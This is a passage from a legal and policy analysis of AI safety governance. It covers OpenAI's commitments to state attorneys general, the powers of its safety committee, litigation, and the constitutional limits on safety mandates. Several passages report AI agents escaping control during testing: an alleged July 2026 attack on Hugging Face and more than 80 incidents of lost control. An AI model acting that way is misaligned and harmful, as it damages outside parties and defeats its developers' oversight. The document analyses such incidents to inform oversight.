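Anthropic and its shareholders can alter their Trust, but OpenAI has less freedom to change its safety oversight. In October 2025 it promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware that a committee of its nonprofit parent would keep the power to stop the release of a model. No statute required this, but OpenAI wanted to restructure without a court fight, and the two officials made the committee one of their conditions.

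### Why one company can owe more than the law requires

An authority can bargain for promises if it could otherwise block something a company wants, or sue the company for something it has done.

In OpenAI's case, this power came from charity law. OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, and its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of the work people do) benefits all of humanity. Nobody owns a charity, and its beneficiaries are often too numerous or vaguely defined to go to court, so the state's attorney general represents them. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California also supervises charities from other states that do business or hold assets there. When OpenAI proposed in 2024 to free its business from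 the nonprofit's control, either attorney general could have asked a court to block the change.

Governments that review mergers and foreign takeovers have similar leverage over companies. In 2025 Japan's Nippon Steel needed the U.S. president's consent to buy U.S. Steel. It agreed to give the U.S. government a "golden share", which carries a veto over certain decisions, and the right to choose one of U.S. Steel's directors.

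A company may also accept new duties to settle a case. In *Local No. 93 v. City of Cleveland* (1986), the Supreme Court held that a judge can approve a settlement that goes further than anything the judge could have ordered after a trial, because the parties consented to it.

Officials who have spent a year reading a company's documents can write terms that fit it much better than a statute would, but only if the company needs something from them. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, quotes very similar mission statements from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which all claim to build AI for humanity's benefit. Only OpenAI has a charity as its parent, so no attorney general could have demanded the same promises from the other two. Officials also have less leverage once they have approved the deal. And because the parties negotiate in private, the public can't tell what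 the officials asked for and failed to get.

### What a court can order after a breach

If a company refuses to settle and loses in court, the judge has less freedom to impose conditions than a negotiator would, because the order has to fit the violation the court found.

Microsoft's antitrust case is a good guide to how far courts will go. In 2001 a federal appeals court agreed that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly in operating systems, but threw out a trial judge's order to split the company in two. The trial judge had held no hearing on the remedy, and the appeals court wanted clearer evidence, before any breakup, that the illegal conduct had preserved the monopoly. In 2002 the next trial judge chose milder measures, ordering Microsoft to set up a compliance committee of at least three directors who had never been its employees. In a settlement with the Department of Justice,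 Microsoft also agreed to give three outside software experts an office on its campus and access to its source code.

A court can order a company that has broken the law to set up a board committee. If an AI developer's directors had never heard about a series of illegal break-ins by its models, an order to report such incidents to a committee would fit the violation well. An order to replace the directors or turn the company into a charity would be much harder to justify.

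Charity law gives judges somewhat more power over an organization's leaders, but judges still use it sparingly. New York's attorney general sued the National Rifle Association, a nonprofit chartered in the state, over its leaders' misuse of money. The judge refused to let her seek to dissolve the association. After a jury found against its former head, Wayne LaPierre, the judge barred him from its management for ten years but declined to appoint an outside monitor, partly because a monitor would be costly and intrusive.

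An order must also be clear enough to obey. After a medical laboratory exposed the details of about 9,300 patients, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered it to adopt a "reasonably designed" security programme. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court struck down the order because it gave judges no definite standard for deciding whether the laboratory had complied.

An order to make AI tests "reasonably safe" could fail for the same reason. A judge could instead specify how to isolate a test network, but would risk getting the technology wrong. Ordering the company to admit outside experts, like those at Microsoft, partly avoids the problem, because the experts can work out the details as the models change.

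### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI first proposed that the nonprofit should stop overseeing its business. After the attorneys general of California and Delaware objected, it announced in 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, is the parent of OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation that runs the business. The terms are in a memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with the nonprofit on 27 October, and in a largely matching statement that Delaware published the next day. In return for these terms, neither attorney general objected to the revised plan.

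| Subject | Promise | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Safety decisions | Directors of OpenAI Group may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests | The memorandum does not define a "safety and security" issue |
| Safety and Security Committee | It belongs to the Foundation and can halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it | The Foundation can change the committee's authority after notifying California |
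| Appointments | The Foundation alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors, and it can remove them | The power lasts only while the Foundation keeps a special class of shares |
| Separate directors | The committee's chair and, within a year, one more director serve only on the Foundation's board | Everyone else can serve on both boards |
| Notice | California hears at least 21 days before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a new mission or weaker appointment rights | California gets no veto and would have to sue |
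| Meetings | Foundation directors are available to California's officials twice a year, and senior company staff every quarter | The memorandum sets no deadline for reporting a safety incident |

The rule on safety decisions is much stricter than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation's directors, who may weigh an extra month of testing against lost sales. OpenAI's directors must disregard lost sales entirely when making these decisions. They could still argue that revenue pays for safety research, or that an early release keeps a careful developer ahead of a reckless one, because both arguments appeal to the mission. A director motivated by the share price could make the same arguments, and an attorney general would find it very hard to prove that motive.

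The committee belongs to the Foundation, so it has no automatic authority over OpenAI Group, a separate corporation with its own board. The memorandum therefore requires the two organizations to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. OpenAI must send this contract to California's attorney general but has not published it. If the company defied the committee, the Foundation could sue it or dismiss its directors. However, most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would largely be acting against themselves.

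California can take disputes over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI can't end the agreement without the state's written consent. The memorandum sets no penalty for breaking it. Only the attorney general and the nonprofit are parties, so a member of the public probably could not sue to enforce it.

### How the committee has used its powers

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is a computer science professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Most of what the public knows about the committee's work comes from his May 2026 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Kolter said that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, and that its requests for more data before a final review had delayed a model on many other occasions.

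This is good evidence that the committee does more than approve what managers send it. The informal delays may be stronger evidence, since they suggest that members read the material and ask questions. But Kolter did not give the public enough detail to tell whether the delays lasted days or months, or whether they made any model safer.

The committee appears to have little help. Not For Private Gain, the advocacy groups' report of September 2026, found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to oversee the company, although it had hired people to give away money. The Foundation also had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization" and that the public benefit corporation "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to describe the committee's role. Still,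 the division of labour he described is odd, because the Foundation is supposed to check the company.

If the committee does lack staff, the Foundation can get more. The memorandum requires OpenAI Group to supply, at no charge, the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. A few analysts would cost almost nothing compared with the Foundation's stake in the company, which the advocacy groups put at nearly $200 billion.

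The public doesn't know whether the committee had heard about the warning signs in the test that led to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI later said that the committee would oversee its investigation. The committee's clearest power, halting a release, would not have helped because OpenAI had not released the model. But the memorandum also gives the committee oversight of model development, so it could probably have demanded better safeguards for the test.

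The advocacy groups also graded OpenAI on 20 promises. They marked five as kept and eight as presumably kept, because they had seen no sign of a breach. They considered three potentially broken: the rule on safety decisions, the supply of resources to the Foundation, and the independence of the company's directors. They marked another as partly kept, one as uncertain and two as not yet due. The groups are critics of OpenAI, but their grades also show how hard it is to check compliance from public information. Almost a year after the agreement, they could confirm only a quarter of its promises.

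OpenAI Group promised to publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, which might help. It had published none by September 2026, about a month before the first was due. The advocacy groups asked it to explain what counts as a safety decision, when the committee had used its powers and what staff the committee had. The memorandum doesn't require any of these details, so OpenAI could comply with a report mostly about its charitable grants.

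### The second independent director

OpenAI kept its promise to appoint another director who would serve only the Foundation. The Foundation named Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline. Christiano is a researcher who helped invent a standard method of training AI systems on human feedback and later worked on AI safety for the US government. He joined the safety committee and can attend meetings of the company's board, but cannot vote there.

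The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics of the company published a year after the agreement, called this the "bare minimum". Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards, including two bank executives who joined in July. OpenAI's *Our structure* defends the overlap as a way to "avoid fragmented governance" and to let the mission and commercial success advance together.

OpenAI's reason makes sense for most decisions. Two boards with different members could block each other, and directors who knew the business only from the Foundation's side would rely more on managers for information. The reason makes much less sense for safety, because the safety committee exists to stop the company when commercial success and the mission conflict. Two directors can't outvote nine on the full board, but they have more influence on the smaller committee, which Kolter chairs.

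Christiano is also a less convenient choice than the critics imply, because he has publicly criticised the industry's progress on safety, including OpenAI's. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour they can verify. Outsiders can currently verify little of what his committee does.

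### Musk v. Altman

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it tens of millions of dollars, argued that its leaders had betrayed its founding mission by turning a charity into a profitable business. He wanted a federal court in California to reverse the change. Musk owns a rival AI developer, xAI, and OpenAI claimed that he was trying to slow a competitor.

In May 2026 an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding. The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, and the restructuring remained in place.

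The case shows the problem with relying on private people to defend a charity's purpose. Few people have both the right to sue and enough money to do so, and those who have both may have motives of their own. Private plaintiffs also have to meet ordinary filing deadlines, but a charity can drift from its mission over many years without an obvious moment to sue. California gives its attorney general ten years to bring a claim over a charitable trust. But the attorney general, whom Musk had named in the suit, asked the judge in early 2025 to dismiss him from it, according to MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025).

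The trial did benefit the public in one way, by forcing OpenAI's directors to answer questions under oath. Without the trial, the public would probably not know about the two delays. Neither attorney general had gotten OpenAI to promise to disclose such decisions.

### California goes to court

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the Foundation and OpenAI Group over the July attack and similar incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment while assuring the public that it had them under control. OpenAI had told the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These incidents varied in seriousness, and the figure is not a count of confirmed attacks on outsiders.

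Bonta's two claims are that OpenAI engaged in unfair competition, which in California includes misleading the public, and that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that endangers a whole community. He did not sue for breach of the memorandum, and he could have brought both claims even if OpenAI had never promised him anything. His choice is understandable because proving a nuisance requires evidence about the tests, whereas a case under the memorandum's rule on safety decisions would probably depend on what the directors were thinking.

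The complaint also suggests the memorandum gave the state less information than it needed. OpenAI had agreed to regular meetings and to "timely information about its operations", but Bonta still had to issue subpoenas, and he says OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. Other states investigated without any agreement. Alabama issued a subpoena in August, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

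OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesman told CBS News, in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem and had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. He said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a challenge that every major developer had identified. His objection has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed incidents. A suit against one company imposes no requirements on its rivals' testing, although they would surely notice if the state won.

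Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, as the Associated Press reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) describes those changes as monitoring systems and secure testing environments.

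The state also seeks penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both defendants, the total would be only $400,000. It could be far higher if the court counted misleading statements separately. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The total was that high because the company had sent out so many separate communications.

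A court order could matter more than the money, but California judges can order only what the evidence supports. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a trial judge had made three companies pay to remove lead paint from homes built before 1981, on the theory that promoting the paint had created a public nuisance. The appeals court limited the order to homes built before 1951 because the evidence did not connect the companies' promotions to later homes. By the same reasoning, Bonta could get an order for better isolation if he proves that poor isolation caused the attacks. To separate OpenAI's two boards, he would have to show that their overlap contributed to the attacks.

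By late November no court had ruled on his claims.

### Facebook's privacy committee

The best precedent for a government-designed board committee at a single technology company is the FTC's 2019 settlement with Facebook (now Meta), which was the agency's second attempt to regulate the company through a settlement.

A 2012 order required Facebook to hire an outside assessor to examine its privacy programme every two years. The accounting firm PwC reported in 2017 that the programme was working effectively. In 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on as many as 87 million users during the period PwC had covered. PwC had relied heavily on what Facebook's managers told it, and auditors could make the same mistake in the audits that Illinois will require.

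The FTC accused Facebook of violating the first order. Facebook paid $5 billion and accepted a new order, which took effect in 2020 and lasts 20 years:

- An independent privacy committee of the board receives regular briefings. Mark Zuckerberg can't remove its members on his own, even though he controls most of the votes.
- Compliance officers run the privacy programme. The committee approves their appointment, and only the committee can remove them.
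- An outside assessor, whom the FTC must approve, gathers its own evidence and may not rely mainly on managers' statements. It reports to the committee.
- Zuckerberg and the compliance officers regularly certify that the company is complying. A false certificate could expose them personally to civil or criminal penalties.

This arrangement does better than OpenAI's on independence, information and staff. It is weaker on power, because the order does not expressly let the privacy committee stop a product, while OpenAI's committee can stop a release. OpenAI's agreements with the states do not provide for an outside assessor or personal certification.

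Two of the FTC's five commissioners voted against the settlement. One of them, Rohit Chopra, argued that a new committee and more paperwork would not change Facebook's behaviour, because the settlement did not change the business model that rewards the company for collecting data.

Later events partly support him. In May 2023 the FTC said that the outside assessor had found gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme that posed substantial risks to the public. It also accused the company of misleading parents about whom their children could contact in a messaging app, and of giving outside developers access to data after promising to cut it off. Much of that conduct took place before the new order took effect, so it is weak evidence of whether the committee worked. The weaknesses in the programme are better evidence because they persisted under the committee's supervision.

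Unlike PwC, however, the assessor reported problems that the FTC could act on. This was most likely because the FTC had changed the assessor's job by requiring independent evidence and keeping a say in who did the work. The personal certificates had less visible effect, since the FTC brought no case against Zuckerberg over them.

The FTC had difficulty acting on the assessor's findings. It proposed to bar Meta from making money from the data of users under 18, and from launching new products until the assessor confirmed that the privacy programme had no serious gaps. Meta called the proposal a political stunt and challenged it in court. Even Alvaro Bedoya, a commissioner who voted to start the process, doubted that the ban on using minors' data was connected closely enough to the original order and the new violations.

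The Federal Reserve had more success with a similar penalty. In February 2018, after Wells Fargo had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it improved its board oversight and risk management. The bank lost more business with each year of delay. It replaced several directors and rebuilt its controls, but the Federal Reserve did not lift the limit until June 2025. The regulator could keep the limit in place for seven years because its examiners already supervised the bank and could check whether the controls worked. California has no examiners inside OpenAI, but if Bonta wins, he could ask the court to forbid the most dangerous tests until an outside expert confirms that the company can contain them.

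## Constitutional and statutory limits on such mandates

Facebook accepted its privacy committee in a settlement, so no court had to decide whether the FTC could have imposed one without the company's consent. A legislature that wants every frontier developer to have a safety committee can't count on their agreement. The simplest argument that it has the power anyway starts from the fact that governments create corporations:

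1. A corporation exists only because a government's law allows it to exist.
2. A government that grants this privilege may attach conditions to it.
3. Internal structure is an ordinary condition. Corporation statutes already require a board of directors, for example, and regular elections to it.
4. So a government may also require a safety committee, or give that committee a veto over releases.

It is hard to dispute that corporations owe their existence to law. Chief Justice John Marshall called a corporation "an artificial being" in *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), and without corporation law the owners of a business would usually be personally liable for its debts. But New Hampshire lost that case because the Supreme Court treated the college's charter as a contract that the state could not rewrite. States, including Delaware, responded by reserving the right to change their corporation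 laws. Delaware could therefore require safety committees even at companies it chartered years ago.

The power to charter corporations doesn't let a government attach any condition it likes. A government generally can't make anyone give up a constitutional right in return for a benefit, and corporations have a right to free speech. The government that charters a company may also not be the one that regulates its AI. Delaware charters most large American companies, but California, New York and Illinois passed the frontier AI laws. Even where a legislature has the power to impose a mandate, an agency may not.

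### Delaware's companies and California's laws

Without the internal affairs doctrine, a company that operates in thirty states might face thirty conflicting sets of rules on how to elect its board, instead of just the rules of the state where it is incorporated.

In *CTS Corp. v. Dynamics Corp. of America* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld an Indiana law on hostile takeovers. Under the law, anyone who bought a large stake in certain Indiana companies could vote the new shares only if the other shareholders agreed. Dynamics, which had raised its stake in CTS from 9.6 to 27.5 percent, argued that the law obstructed interstate commerce. Justice Lewis Powell wrote that few principles of company law are as firmly established as a state's authority over the corporations it charters. Five years earlier, the Court had struck down an Illinois takeover law that also covered companies from other states.

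*CTS* strongly supports Delaware's power to regulate Delaware companies. It is weaker authority against California, because the Court did not need to decide what a state may demand of a company it did not charter.

The Delaware Supreme Court took up that question in *VantagePoint v. Examen* (2005). VantagePoint, an investment firm, owned 83 percent of the preferred shares in Examen, a Delaware company, and wanted to block a merger. Under Delaware law all the shareholders voted together, so VantagePoint would lose. A California statute gave preferred shareholders a separate vote at out-of-state companies with most of their business and shareholders in California, and VantagePoint argued that the statute covered Examen. The court applied only Delaware law and held that the Constitution generally required it to do so. California's courts have been less deferential to the law of the state of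 incorporation, and in 1982 one of them applied another part of the same statute to a Utah company.

Suppose California required every large frontier developer to have a safety committee of independent directors with a veto over releases, and barred the rest of the board from overruling or dissolving the committee. Northlight, a hypothetical developer, is a Delaware corporation headquartered in San Francisco. Its three committee members reject a new model, but the full board votes six to three to release it.

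In a Delaware court, the board would probably win, because it can take back any power it gave a committee. In a California court, the attorney general could reply that Northlight can obey both states' laws, because Delaware allows shareholders to write such a committee into the charter. But a founder with most of the votes could refuse, and Northlight would then be breaking California's law because of how its controlling shareholder voted. A shareholder's vote on the charter looks very much like an internal affair, and California could easily lose in its own courts too.

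California would be in a much better position if it worded the statute to forbid anyone to release a frontier model in the state until a qualified person who does not run product development has approved it in writing. The rule would apply equally to a partnership, and Northlight could give the job to a committee, an officer or an outside firm. New York's cybersecurity regulation is somewhat similar, since it requires insurers, including some from other states, to appoint a chief information security officer.

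The reworded law would still have to satisfy the dormant commerce clause, which bars states from discriminating against or excessively burdening trade with other states. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from the offspring of tightly confined sows, although nearly all of the farms were outside the state. California can therefore regulate how companies make products that they sell there, and it has an even stronger claim to regulate tests that a developer runs in San Francisco.

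Under the safer wording, California would no longer decide who holds the veto, so Northlight could give it to an officer whom the chief executive can dismiss. The state could partly fix this by protecting that officer from retaliation. In *Lidow v. Superior Court* (2012), a state appeals court applied California law to the former chief executive of a Delaware company, who said the company had dismissed him for complaining about possible misconduct. The court reasoned that such a dismissal affects the public and is more than an internal matter.

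Delaware could require the committee directly, but a company that disliked the rule could reincorporate elsewhere, as Tesla did when it moved to Texas in 2024. Congress could require it wherever a company is incorporated, as it already has with audit committees for listed companies and risk committees for large banks.

### Federal preemption

Congress can also override (preempt) state AI laws, but so far it has declined to. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

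President Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, of 11 December 2025, he told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. States whose laws are "onerous" also lose access to some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Justice Department created the task force in January. A memo described in CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* lists the task force's possible arguments: that a state law is illegal, that it unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, or that existing federal regulations override it.

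None of this cancels a state law. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts the order with airline deregulation, when Congress itself barred states from regulating fares and routes. The task force must persuade a judge in each case. A preemption argument against the frontier laws is especially difficult because Congress has passed no comparable statute for them to conflict with.

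In July 2026 the FTC offered another theory, seeking comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, answered that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Even if the FTC adopts the statement, judges don't have to follow it. By the end of November neither the FTC nor the task force appeared to have won a court ruling on preemption.

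The Justice Department has backed xAI against two states, but neither case concerned catastrophic risk. In April it joined the company's suit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. In August it supported the company's challenge to Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools, which make fake nude images of real people. A federal judge was then considering whether to block the ban (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

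Political pressure may have been more effective than litigation. In February 2026 the White House told a leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring large frontier developers to publish safety plans. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate.

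The FRONTIER Act, pending in Congress, would preempt state laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting (Section 9(b)). That list does not include board structure, so a state law requiring a safety committee might survive. Illinois's yearly audit requirement could be preempted, depending on whether a duty enacted in 2026 but starting in 2028 counts as new.

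That clause may change. On 19 November Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, published a summary of a version that would use "floor preemption" instead, which lets a state keep any law more protective than the federal one. Someone would still have to decide which law is more protective if, say, a state requires stricter audits but allows slower incident reports. Trahan's version has better prospects since the November elections, which gave Democrats at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Those majorities are too small to override a veto from Trump.

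Both sides of the preemption debate have a reasonable case. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argued at a panel in December that inconsistent state rules cost small businesses the most. Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator behind the failed bill, objected to proposals for a three-year federal freeze on state laws. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Schruers's point about small businesses is a weak objection to the frontier laws, because their heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

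### When an agency acts without clear authority

A federal agency might try to require safety committees under a statute it already enforces. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, has repeatedly had difficulty defending such rules in court.

In 1988 the SEC barred stock exchanges from listing companies that reduced the voting power of existing shareholders, for example by issuing new shares with ten votes each. In *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (1990), a federal appeals court in Washington struck down the rule. The court held that Congress had let the agency regulate what companies tell shareholders before a vote but had left the distribution of votes to the states. The judges also saw no obvious limit to the SEC's theory, which would have let the agency use its control over access to the stock market to write an entire federal company law.

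*Chamber of Commerce v. SEC* (2005) reviewed a rule the SEC had adopted after trading scandals at mutual funds. Funds that wanted certain exemptions from the law had to have an independent chair and a board with at least 75 percent independent directors. The same appeals court agreed that the SEC had the authority to require this, because Congress had let it attach conditions to exemptions. But the court found that the SEC had not properly considered the costs of the conditions, or the alternative of making funds disclose whether their chair was independent. The SEC readopted the rule eight days later, and in 2006 the court rejected it again because the SEC had relied on new evidence without letting the public comment on it.

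The most recent of these cases shows that even a disclosure duty can fail if the agency lacks authority for it. In 2021, the SEC approved rules from the Nasdaq stock exchange that required most of its listed companies to have at least two directors from specified groups, including one woman, or explain why they did not. Companies also had to publish statistics on their directors' sex, race and sexual orientation. In *Alliance for Fair Board Recruitment v. SEC* (2024), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the approval by nine votes to eight. The majority found that the rules had too little to do with the purposes of the securities laws, such as preventing fraud and manipulation. The dissenters thought that the SEC had only a modest role in reviewing a private exchange's rules, and that investors wanted the information.

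Courts would probably strike down an SEC rule requiring AI safety committees unless Congress passed a new statute authorizing it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act provided that authority for audit committees because Congress itself specified the requirements and ordered the SEC to make exchanges enforce them.

State law limits state agencies in a similar way. In 2014 New York's highest court struck down New York City's limit on the size of sugary drinks because the city's health board had made a policy choice that belonged to elected legislators. That ruling matters for the new office that will administer the RAISE Act. If the office asks developers to say more about their internal governance, it will be adding detail to a duty the legislature created. A rule requiring every developer to have a board committee would be much easier to challenge in court.

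### Compelled speech

When a state makes a company publish something, it compels speech, and the First Amendment limits its power to do so. Much depends on which test a judge applies. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three:

| Test | When it applies | What the state must show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | By default, when a law requires particular speech | A compelling interest and a law narrowly tailored to it | The law falls |
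| Intermediate scrutiny, from the *Central Hudson* case | To commercial speech | A substantial interest that the law directly advances, with no more burden than necessary | Uncertain |
| *Zauderer* review | To commercial speech that is purely factual and uncontroversial | A reasonable connection to a substantial interest, and no undue burden | The law survives |

Commercial speech includes advertising, but judges disagree about how much else it covers. Some would also limit *Zauderer* to disclosures that correct misleading advertisements.

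xAI's challenge to California's AB 2013 is the leading AI case. The law requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. It lists twelve topics, including where the data came from, how much there is, and whether it contains personal information or copyrighted work. xAI, which now calls itself SpaceXAI, sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop California from enforcing the law during the case.

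Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request on 4 March 2026. According to the extracts in Reason's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between AI models. He was inclined to see them as factual and uncontroversial, but he applied intermediate scrutiny instead of *Zauderer* because the case did not involve misleading advertising. xAI had not shown that it was likely to win, although Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that it would once there was more evidence.

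xAI also argued that forcing it to reveal trade secrets would take its property without compensation. That argument is stronger for models that xAI released before the law existed, when it had less reason to expect disclosure. But the company relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals", in Bernal's words, which Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published summaries without suing. xAI would have to explain why a similar summary would hurt it more. The safety frameworks raise less of a problem because California's SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets.

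xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. At the hearing on 18 November the judges seemed sceptical of the company's case and mentioned recent rulings that upheld disclosure laws, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. But Judge Danielle Forrest also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had published no decision by 28 November, and AB 2013 remained in force, Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports.

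A narrow ruling would affect only the injunction. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could endanger the frontier laws in California, Illinois and New York. The campaigners interviewed for the article oppose xAI and think the company will probably lose.

### Why a safety framework is more exposed than a data summary

The Ninth Circuit's climate ruling in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, issued nine days before xAI's hearing, is probably a better guide to the safety frameworks than AB 2013 is. Business groups had challenged two California laws, and Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains how the court divided the required disclosures into three categories.

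Companies must report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. The court treated these figures as commercial speech and let the duty stand under intermediate scrutiny. It applied strict scrutiny to the duty to report emissions by suppliers and customers, and found that duty probably unconstitutional. It also found it probably unconstitutional to require reports on how climate change might threaten a company's finances, because they require predictions and contested value judgements in a format chosen by the state.

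Northlight's safety framework would contain both facts and predictions. "Before each release, our staff give the model 200 questions on virology" is a fact about the company's procedures, much like a figure for its emissions. "A model that scores below 80 percent poses no unacceptable risk of a biological attack" combines a prediction with a judgement about how much danger people should tolerate. A training-data summary contains hardly any such predictions or judgements.

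Existing case law gives developers such as xAI a plausible challenge to SB 53. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a law that made online businesses report on the risks their services posed to children, partly because it required them to "opine on" those risks. Those reports went to the attorney general on request, not to the public, so keeping safety assessments confidential might not overcome the same objection.

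California has some good replies. The law on children required companies to judge which speech was harmful, while a frontier framework mostly addresses whether a model can help someone build a weapon or attack a network. Another Ninth Circuit panel suggested in 2024 that a state could make social media companies disclose their existing moderation policies, and much of a framework describes existing policy. Preventing mass deaths is also a stronger interest than informing investors. But the climate-risk reporting requirement failed even though it did not involve censorship either.

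Disclosure requirements may be harder to defend under the First Amendment than direct regulation, even though California chose disclosure partly because it interferes less with companies. The judges in the climate case thought that California could have regulated emissions directly instead of making companies write about them. By the same reasoning, a state might be on firmer constitutional ground if it ordered developers to isolate their test networks than if it only required them to publish a risk assessment.

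*Sanchez* is a preliminary ruling. The court decided only whether to block the laws during the lawsuit, and it split two to one. Judge Bennett would have blocked even the duty to report a company's own emissions, according to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026). If the Supreme Court adopted his view, it would also threaten requirements for training-data summaries. Ninth Circuit rulings also don't bind federal judges in New York or Illinois.

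An audit compels less speech than a framework does. Letting an auditor read test logs is conduct, like letting a health inspector into a kitchen, but making the developer publish the auditor's findings, as Illinois does, raises a First Amendment problem. Whether Northlight followed its own rules is largely a factual matter, but Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges are more wary of disclosures that undercut a company's own message. In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), an appeals court struck down a requirement that companies state that certain products had not been found "DRC conflict free", meaning free of minerals that fund armed groups in or near the Democratic Republic of Congo. An adequacy assessment would be more vulnerable to challenge than a compliance audit because it is largely an opinion. Illinois could avoid most of the difficulty by having a state agency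 publish the auditor's findings.

### xAI's case against Colorado

Colorado's 2024 AI Act went beyond disclosure by requiring developers of AI for high-stakes decisions, such as hiring and health care, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. xAI sued in April 2026, arguing that it would have to retrain or constrain its chatbot, Grok, to fit the state's view of fairness (National Law Review, *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law*, 2026). It also argued that the law regulated conduct far outside Colorado, since the law could apply to any system that affected a single resident.

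On 14 May, before any court had ruled, Colorado's governor signed a replacement law that relies mainly on notices. The case therefore set no precedent, although it may have encouraged the state to drop the original law.

Bernal had stressed that nothing in AB 2013 suggested a plan to censor models. A requirement to have a safety committee also doesn't dictate a model's output. A veto over releases is a little harder to defend, because if a model's output counts as the developer's speech, a law that delays the model's release delays that speech. This objection is weak while the company's own directors hold the veto, but would be stronger if a developer needed permission from a state-licensed assessor. Courts haven't settled whether model output is speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to say that a chatbot's output was speech.

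### Rules about who may be a director

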